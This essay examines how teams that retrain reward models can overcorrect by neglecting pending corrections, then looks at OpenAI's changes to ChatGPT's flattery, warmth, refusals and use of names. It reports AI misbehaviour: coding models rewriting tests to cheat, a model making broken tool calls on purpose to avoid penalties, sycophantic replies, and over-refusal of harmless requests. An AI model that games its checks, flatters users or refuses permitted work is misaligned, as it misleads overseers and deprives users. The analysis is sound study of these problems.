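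| Adjustment fraction (α) | The share of the gap between target and measured behaviour that the team tries to correct each time it decides |
| Supply-line weight (β) | The share of the pending corrections that the team subtracts from the gap first |

The supply line is the hardest of these to measure. A beer game player who orders 8 cases eventually receives 8, but a team that rewrites a guideline doesn't know whether the change will reduce a fault by 2 points or 10. Even a team that remembers all its changes has to estimate their combined effect, so a β below 1 could come from a bad estimate as well as from neglect.

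Supply-line underweighting can cause trouble here only under three conditions:

1. The team chooses its next correction before the last one shows.
2. Corrections add up, so that two of them change the policy more than one does.
3. The team can't quickly undo them.

A team that tests each fix before choosing the next has an empty supply line, so it cannot underweight corrections that have yet to take effect. It can still make a single correction too large, but remembering earlier corrections wouldn't help with that.

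The first condition depends less on the length of the delay than on how many decisions the team makes during it. A five-week delay is harmless if the team decides every five weeks and looks at the results each time, while a five-hour delay could cause overshooting if someone adjusted the reward every hour.

The second condition often holds because labels accumulate. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy each round, but earlier corrections carried over because the old labels stayed in the data for the next reward model. Nie and colleagues also trained each reward model on everything collected so far. The effects may not add up exactly, since a second batch of labels against long answers may teach a reward model little beyond what it learned from the first. Corrections that act directly on the reward are more likely to add up in full, so if two people each subtract half a point for the same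 behaviour, the reward for it falls by a whole point.

The third condition depends on what the team has changed. The team can delete a line from a prompt in minutes, but to remove the influence of a batch of labels, it must retrain the reward model and the policy without that batch.

### Two teams and one fault

Suppose 48% of a chatbot's answers end with a follow-up question and its developers want 40%, so the fault is 8 percentage points. They decide on corrections in weekly rounds, and each correction takes four rounds to show.

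Two teams work on the fault, one by changing the labelling guidelines and the other by adjusting the reward directly. Each team tries to correct half of the measured gap, without counting the corrections still pending. The measured gap stays at 8 points for four rounds, so each team makes a 4-point correction four times. Together they apply 32 points of correction before the first takes effect.

In round 5, exactly 40% of answers end with a question. Both teams see no gap from the target and do nothing, but earlier corrections that have not yet taken effect will lower the share by another 24 points. It falls to 16% by round 8. By then the teams have started pushing it back up, again without accounting for corrections still on the way, and it reaches 88% in round 13.

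Either team alone would behave like the shop manager with an α of 0.5, whose swings grew slowly. Together they have an α of 1, more than twice the stability limit of 0.445 for this delay.

The table gives the points of correction that both teams together apply in each round, depending on what they count.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither counts anything pending | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
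| Each counts only its own corrections | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Both count all corrections | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Like Sterman's property developers, neither team in the middle row has forgotten anything, but together they apply nearly twice the correction they need.

A shared record solves the problem for two teams that each correct half the gap. Three such teams would also have to agree on who fixes what, because they would apply 12 points in the first round, before any of them could read the others' entries.

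Real teams are unlikely to make errors this large, because people in neighbouring teams talk to each other and somebody would probably ask why four weeks of work had changed nothing.

### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Most experiments on repeated retraining follow a fixed procedure, with nobody deciding what to correct. The most thorough of these is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), who asked whether retraining cures overoptimisation, only postpones it, or brings it back in a new form each round. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score on its reward model keeps rising while its true quality stops improving or falls.

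The researchers ran four rounds with a small language model as the policy. A much larger reward model supplied all the labels in place of human annotators, which gave the researchers a "true" score to compare with the policy's score on the reward model it was trained on. In each round, they collected labels on the latest policy's outputs, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again.

Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds, though a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design. The best results came from keeping all the labels from earlier rounds and restarting the policy from its original state each time. When each round continued from the previous policy instead, the policy overoptimised in the second round and couldn't recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third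 and fourth. Retraining came close to converging in the best design and stalled in the worst, and the researchers report no oscillation.

This is good news about the procedure, but supply-line neglect could not have appeared, because the labelling standard never changed, nobody chose any corrections, and each round finished before the next began.

In a smaller experiment, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equally large sets of comparisons, one drawn only from early models and the other partly from newer ones. Human annotators preferred the second policy, so the benefit of repeated retraining doesn't come just from having more data. But the experiment compared only two finished training runs, so it can't show whether quality would swing over many rounds.

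A successful repair to a reward model can also look like a failure. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model and listed the bad habits that its reward model encouraged. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. They then retrained the reward model on about 30,000 existing comparisons and about 15,000 new ones, which paired good replies with replies that had the listed habits. As before, a policy trained against the new reward model at first improved on an outside test of counselling and then got worse. But it had mostly found different exploits (ways to raise its score without giving better replies).

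A team that watched only the outside test would see the same decline after the repair as before it. It might conclude that the repair was too weak and apply it again, even though the old habits had largely disappeared and the policy had developed new ones.

Exploits can also come and go without any correction. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers trained two small models to write code and let them rewrite the tests that determined their reward. For about the first ten training steps, the models tried to cheat but wrote tests that their own code failed. They then solved the problems properly until about step 25, when they began cheating again, this time successfully. This happened in all five repetitions with each model. A team that had changed the reward at step 10 would probably have credited the change for the improvement, then blamed it when the cheating returned.

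Meta's record comes closest to showing a real team at work. Nie and colleagues tracked twelve measures of their model's behaviour over 15 versions and report that several overshot and then came back. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team brought it back down by changing its guidelines and data mix. Refusals of harmless requests rose above 30% on internal tests in versions 5 and 6 and later settled at around 20%. The team attributes such swings to overcautious safety tuning that later versions corrected, and calls the process "fundamentally stable and convergent".

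The trend over all 15 versions supports this, but we can't tell from the record how well the team counted its pending corrections. The ordering rule also produces a fading swing when a manager counts a third of the supply line, as in the shop example. Random differences between versions would look similar too, since an unusually bad version tends to be followed by a better one. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know when the team made each correction and what it believed was already on the way.

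Version 12 was the clearest setback. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The researchers attribute the drop to optimizing the policy too far into a region where the reward model was unreliable. In terms of the ordering rule, this is closer to one oversized correction than to the same correction made twice.

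### Where the comparison is weak and where it is strong

Unlike the beer game's players, retraining teams can test a policy before releasing it, so they often learn about an overshoot before users do. Jackson and colleagues run every new version of Composer through a set of tests and deploy it only if nothing has become significantly worse. Teams can also check a correction partway along the supply line. As soon as they retrain a reward model, they can give it stored outputs with and without the fault and see whether it now scores the faulty ones lower.

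Such a check isn't a complete substitute for waiting. Nie and colleagues tried to stop their reward model from rewarding emoji by deleting every emoji from the text it scored. Although this corrected the reward model, the policy's average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

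Unlike beer game players, who can't return unwanted beer, teams can also go back to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. But going back restores the fault that retraining was meant to fix, and the labels that caused the overshoot remain in the data unless someone removes them.

Developers normally keep records of which data and settings went into each version. Like a firm's purchasing records, these help more with remembering changes than with judging their effects, because a list of changes doesn't show how much each will alter the policy.

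Overcorrection is also more likely here than in a simple inventory problem, partly because new exploits hide the effect of earlier fixes. Cursor, the company that makes Composer, reports that training on many more artificial tasks brought unexpected exploits as the model became more skilled. Its engineers had earlier found the model deliberately making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples without penalising them.

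Responsibility may also be divided. *Llama 2* used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each with its own labels and guidelines. A correction to one can show up as a fault in the other. Bai and colleagues found that an early policy was too focused on avoiding harm and not helpful enough, and they partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. If separate groups handle the two goals, each may respond to a change that the other has already begun to reverse.

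Many labels come from outside firms, which adds a delay and makes the size of a correction harder to predict. The firm has to explain a new guideline to its annotators, who may apply it more strictly or more loosely than the developer intended. *Llama 2* reports that models trained to imitate written examples could differ markedly depending on which firm supplied the examples. A developer that changes firms mid-correction could easily mistake the new annotators' habits for a change in the policy.

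### Overcorrection without a bullwhip

A team that retrains reward models can overcorrect as a single shop manager does, but this isn't a bullwhip effect. A bullwhip effect requires a chain of orders, with swings that grow from stage to stage. Labels, reward model and policy form a sequence, but no stage places orders with the one before it.

Policy training enlarges small preferences, sometimes dramatically. In OpenAI's case, the reward applied only to a personality that produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but mentions of goblins still spread to the rest. This happens because the training algorithm keeps strengthening whatever the reward favours, so it would happen even if everyone involved accounted for every pending correction. But it makes overshooting easier, as a strong response to the drug did in Jörg's simulated patients.

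The labelling business may have a real chain of orders. If a developer suddenly doubles its order for labels, a labelling firm may recruit more annotators than it needs, perhaps through agencies that recruit even more. That could produce a bullwhip effect in the demand for annotators, though not in how the policy behaves. Nie and colleagues mention outside labelling firms but give no figures for orders, so an amplification ratio can't be calculated from their paper.

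### How to test the idea

None of these studies measured how much of its pending work a retraining team takes into account, so applying the supply-chain findings to such teams is an inference. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test it.

Each participant would manage one simulated chatbot for 40 rounds. In each round, they would see the share of answers with a certain fault and choose how large a correction to make. The instructions would state exactly how much each correction removes, how long it takes to show and how the fault varies by chance. Because participants would work alone and know how the fault varies, they couldn't blame a partner and would have no good reason to expect the fault to grow. Researchers could then fit the ordering rule to each person's decisions to estimate α and β, as Sterman did.

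Half of the participants would see the result of each correction before the next decision, and the other half would wait four rounds. If people neglect pending corrections, only the group that waits should overshoot repeatedly. In a second comparison, some participants would see the total of their pending corrections beside the current gap. In a third, two people would be responsible for the same fault, with or without a shared record.

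People can do tasks of this general kind in a laboratory. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants designed rewards for a simulated robot that had to find its way across a grid. The researchers compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing one reward for all of them at once, but they did not vary how long the results took to appear.

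The participants should include people who train models for a living, since they may have learned to wait for results. A later version could replace the simulated chatbot with real training runs on models as small as those Wolf and colleagues used. The effects of corrections would then be uncertain, and researchers could test whether people who count all their pending corrections in the simple task still do so when they have to estimate the effects.

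A developer could also review the size of each of its past corrections, along with the visible gap and the corrections pending at the time. If new corrections were no smaller when more was pending, that would suggest the team had neglected the pending ones. It wouldn't prove neglect, because a team that expected new exploits might sensibly have kept correcting. The same problem makes real firms hard to study.

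### Practices for retraining teams

The safest practice is to test one correction before choosing the next for the same fault. This follows from arithmetic, whether or not retraining teams share the beer game players' habits. The drawback is that the fault remains while the team waits. If the fault is doing harm, the team can meanwhile use a quick fix that is easy to remove, such as OpenAI's prompt instruction, and decide in advance which later version should work without it.

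Teams that can't wait should keep a log of pending corrections. Each entry should record the fault, the change, its expected effect, the first version that will include it and the date by which the effect should be visible. The log should also subtract the expected effects from the current gap, so that if the gap is 8 points and the pending corrections should close 6, it displays 2. Knowing the right total did little to make players in the constant-demand beer games count their supply line, so a list that people have to remember to consult may not change much.

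The effect of a pending change is uncertain, so a range describes it better than a single number. Suppose a pending change will remove between 2 and 6 points of an 8-point gap. If the team corrects another 2 points now, the total correction will be between 4 and 8 points, so it can't overshoot. The team can correct any remaining gap after it sees the result of the first change.

Each log entry also needs an end date. If a team still counts a correction that never worked, like the deletion of emoji at Meta, the fault will remain, much as a shop stays short of stock when nobody records that a delivery was lost. If the date passes without a measurable effect, someone should find out why before the team makes the same change again.

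Baldo and colleagues have automated something similar. Every five training steps, a language model looks for new exploits and can write a penalty for one of them. Each penalty takes half a point off the reward of any reply that uses the exploit. The system shows this model the penalties already in force, and a second check rejects any new penalty that covers the same behaviour as an existing one. The counselling model's average test score near the end of training was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. The researchers didn't report a run without the duplicate check, so we don't know how much of the gain is due to it.

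Making smaller changes between versions helps when a team can't keep track of everything. After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided that the reward model should prefer a new version's responses to the old version's in fewer than 65% of comparisons, and ideally in about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. Three versions is a small sample, and the team changed its guidelines and data at the same time, so the limit may explain only part of the improvement.

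Correcting in small steps can make up for not counting the corrections already under way, but it is slow. In the two-team example, each team would have to correct less than about 22% of the gap per round to keep the swings from growing, and only about 5% to avoid overshooting altogether. At that pace, the fault would last for many more rounds.

Teams should also measure as consistently as possible. Nie and colleagues kept their labelling guidelines mostly the same from batch to batch and believe this is why newer labels didn't conflict with older ones. The *Llama 2* team had annotators compare outputs from the old and new policies in the same round of labelling. If annotators have become stricter since the last round, they will be stricter with both policies, and the team won't mistake the added strictness for a fault that needs correcting.

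## Corrections to flattery and refusal in deployed chatbots

AI companies seldom publish details of how they correct their models, but users notice when a chatbot's manner changes, and companies sometimes explain the change. Since early 2025, users or OpenAI have found ChatGPT too flattering, too cold, too cautious and too reluctant to use people's names. Each time, OpenAI has at least partly reversed the change.

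Ignoring pending corrections could produce reversals like these, but so could three other causes. Users may want different things from a chatbot, so every change brings complaints from those who preferred the old version. The company may have measured the fault badly and corrected the wrong thing, or by the wrong amount. Or it may have changed its mind about how the model should behave.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

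On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that an update often combines many small changes that the company has tested separately. The company trains the model on several reward signals at once, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

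The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Other changes aimed to make better use of fresher data and of what ChatGPT remembers about each user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how much a small change in them could matter. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, while users' ratings score it 3 points above. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total reward and users' ratings make up the rest, the flattering reply loses 0.8 points and gains 0.6, so the frank reply scores higher. If the main signal's share falls to 70%, the flattering reply loses 0.7 points and gains 0.9, so training makes flattery more common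 even though the main signal still scores the flattering reply 1 point lower.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The model did well on stored test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the company judged their reaction partly by thumbs-up ratings, so flattery that earned more reward in training would probably have improved the trial results too. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were good.

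Poor measurement explains the sycophantic GPT‑4o update better than neglect of pending corrections does. OpenAI wasn't trying to correct for too little flattery, so it had no earlier correction to forget. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is also a measurement problem. The update resembles the example of two teams working on one fault in one way, because changes that looked harmless separately did harm together.

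By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it responded quickly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, as it later noted in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on its next major model. Restoring an older model and also instructing it to flatter less could have overcorrected the problem, but OpenAI notes that such instructions have less effect than training. They are also easy to remove, so one of the three conditions for harmful double correction was missing.

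### GPT-5 and the complaints of coldness

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, by scoring replies for sycophancy during training and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages likely to draw out bad replies, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model, a drop of 64%. In early tests with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying ones.

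Many people disliked the result. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* describes users taken aback by GPT-5's "cold" manner and short answers. OpenAI had announced it would withdraw its older models, but just over 24 hours later it said it would bring back GPT-4o, and it did so for paying subscribers.

This looks like an overcorrection, and the conditions for double counting may have existed. After the April failure, OpenAI announced several fixes for the same fault, including changes to its training, its system prompts and its use of feedback. If different people had each planned a fix large enough to correct the whole fault, the combined effect would have been too strong.

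But by OpenAI's own measure, the correction to sycophancy hadn't overshot, because the score was still above zero and the company said it wanted to improve it further. Users were complaining about a lack of warmth, which is a different quality. A team that accounted for every pending correction to flattery could still have produced a cold model if training against flattery also made replies less friendly.

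Later in August, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" by adding small touches such as "Good question". According to the announcement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If those tests were sound, OpenAI could add warmth without bringing back flattery, so GPT-5's earlier coldness may have been a side effect that the company hadn't measured well enough before release. OpenAI still seems to be trying to reduce flattery.

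Users also disagreed in their complaints. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer about to launch a product built on GPT-5 objected to the change towards warmth and to the phrase "Great question!" in its replies. People who post complaints aren't a representative sample, so we can't tell how many users were on each side. Some who missed GPT-4o may also have objected more to suddenly losing a familiar model than to the tone of the new one.

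### A warmer model, then a calmer one

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed several qualities of GPT-5 at once so that it would respond better to people in distress. Working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reduced responses that fell short of its standards in these conversations by 65% to 80%.

On 12 November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, whose standard version, GPT-5.1 Instant, was warmer by default. The company said preferences about style vary between people and even between conversations, and it expanded the choice of preset personalities to eight, from "Professional" to "Quirky". This is the clearest sign that OpenAI saw differences between users as part of the problem. No single setting could have satisfied everyone, however carefully the company kept track of its corrections.

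OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the warmer model, GPT-5.1 Instant, also scored slightly below the October version on safety tests for disallowed sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT). It still did better than the August version on all four. Early measurements with real users suggested that it did worse on emotional reliance but slightly better on mental health, though both results were very uncertain.

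The two kinds of test gave different results on emotional reliance for GPT-5.1 Thinking, a warmer version that reasons at greater length. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on stored conversations but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the improvement. The results can differ because the stored conversations are deliberately difficult and often contain bad replies from earlier models. But a team that saw only one result could easily make a correction that a team with the other would reverse.

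OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, only 29 days after GPT-5.1. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that the company was developing several releases at once and had been working on this one for "many months". Much of the work must have come before OpenAI could see how the public liked GPT-5.1's warmer tone. When releases overlap like this, a team might correct the same fault twice. However, the release notes copied in Devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse* (2025) describe GPT-5.2 Instant as keeping the warmer tone, not adding to it.

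OpenAI then moved the other way, giving GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone on 10 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Three weeks later it replaced the model with GPT-5.3 Instant. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the older model could sound "cringe" and made unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. It said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

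OpenAI had therefore increased warmth in August and November and reduced it in February and March. It can't have overlooked a pending correction in November, because the August change took effect within about a day and OpenAI had nearly three months to observe it. The February and March changes look more like that mistake, since GPT-5.3 was probably well advanced when the February update came out. But they were changes to different models. If OpenAI built GPT-5.3 from a version without the February update, the new model needed its own correction, and the March change didn't duplicate the February one.

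OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), released on 5 May, promised more concise answers and a more natural tone. On 28 May OpenAI changed the model to give fewer overly long responses, according to release notes that tech234a (2026) reposted in *GPT-5.5 Instant Update*. OpenAI may have made this second change toward shorter answers without waiting to see the effect of the first. It may just as easily have seen that answers were still too long, since a released model produces evidence within days.

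Users still disagreed about flattery in September. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some thought it was as bad as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Part of the difficulty is that sycophancy varies by subject. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of its Claude models' conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both unusually high rates.

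A chatbot's overall rate of sycophancy can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 5% of all others. If relationships make up a tenth of its conversations, the overall rate is 7%. If their share doubles, the rate rises to 9%, and a team that watches only the overall rate might correct a model that hasn't changed.

### A model that refused too much

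GPT-5.3 was also OpenAI's response to user complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded preachy, particularly on sensitive topics. OpenAI said the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" but gave no refusal rate for either model, so the size of the swing is unknown. Meta's refusal figures for its character model are more useful for measuring a swing but don't show when the team decided on each correction.

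In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first says it can't help anyone hit a real target at long range, then gives the basic physics and asks whether the question is about a game, a story or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant agrees to help, asks about the bow and arrow, and works through an example. A refusal rate might have missed some of the problem here, because both replies could count as answers even though the first would annoy many more people.

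GPT-5.2's caution might have come from several safety corrections whose combined effect nobody had added up, or from a single correction that spread too far. "Take a breath" could be good advice for someone in distress, and the model may have learned this manner in the October training and then used it in ordinary conversations. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't said which change made the model so cautious. If a single correction did spread too far, the fault is more like the spread of goblins from one personality to the rest of ChatGPT than like ordering the same goods twice.

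OpenAI may have changed its aim, though this seems less likely. Its *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the safety measures as largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant, but the company could still have decided to accept slightly more risk in return for fewer refusals.

Measuring how often the model answers harmful requests would help to show whether it has become better at telling them from harmless ones. If refusals of harmless requests fall from 12% to 4% and the model answers no more harmful requests than before, it has improved. If it answers three times as many harmful requests, the company has probably just made the model less strict. Users who want more caution would judge that change differently from users who want less, even if they agreed on every number.

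### An instruction about names

The most promising case of double correction is small. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. Using names had once been part of its appeal, since the example of GPT-5.1's warmer style that OpenAI published a year earlier opens by addressing the user as Ron. OpenAI instructed the model to use names less often.

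After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, one user reported that ChatGPT hadn't used their name in six conversations, despite knowing it. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel announced a fix in December and said the company had asked "the previous model" to use names less and had "overcorrected" (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*).

This could have happened in three ways. OpenAI may have made the original instruction too strong. GPT-6.2 may have followed the same instruction more strictly than the earlier model did. Or GPT-6.2's training may already have made it use names less, so the instruction left in place was correcting a fault that no longer existed. Only the third would be a failure to account for an earlier correction. The instruction against goblins carried the same risk.

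Bleuel's short post doesn't settle the matter. ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions to avoid their names unless they asked, which would mean an instruction was still in force, but chatbots often give unreliable accounts of their own instructions. The people who complained in September and in November may also have wanted different things, although Bleuel's word "overcorrected" suggests that the company had missed its own target.

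OpenAI could find the cause by running GPT-6.2 on the same conversations with and without the instruction. Suppose OpenAI wants names in 10% of replies, and the model uses them in almost none with the instruction. If the model uses names in 10% of replies without the instruction, the instruction was unnecessary. If it uses them in 60%, the model needs an instruction, but a weaker one. Running the earlier model with the same instruction would then show whether the instruction was always too strong or GPT-6.2 follows it more strictly.

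### Records that would identify the cause

The public evidence shows that OpenAI repeatedly reversed changes to its models' behaviour, but it doesn't show that ignoring pending corrections caused any of the reversals. The April 2025 update is the only case where the company published enough detail to make one explanation, poor measurement, clearly better than the others.

Most announcements start with users' complaints and give little information about which of the company's earlier changes caused the fault. A team that kept its own records this way could make the same mistake as the beer game players who blamed their customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the dates when new models reached users, such as 7 October for GPT-6 in ordinary chats. To test whether the company neglected pending corrections, we would also need to know when it decided on each correction, what effect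 it expected and when it first measured the result.

Each explanation predicts something different about the full record.

| Explanation | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| The company ignored pending corrections | It chose a new correction before measuring the last one, and made it large enough to close the whole visible gap |
| Users want different things | After each change, some groups of users became more satisfied and others less |
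| The measure was poor | The measured fault was near its target when complaints began, but a better test of the same replies finds a problem |
| The company changed its aim | It changed its written target before it decided on the correction |

Suppose a fault is 8 points above a company's target, and on 1 November the company decides to reduce it by 6 points. The correction will first show on 11 December. On 20 November, with the fault still 8 points above target, the company plans another correction. If it aims to remove all 8 points rather than the remaining 2, it has ignored the first correction, unless it has good evidence that the first one will fail.

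The company would also have to record which earlier corrections each new model contains. For the calmer tone of early 2026, this record would show whether GPT-5.3 already had the February change when OpenAI decided how much calmer to make the model.
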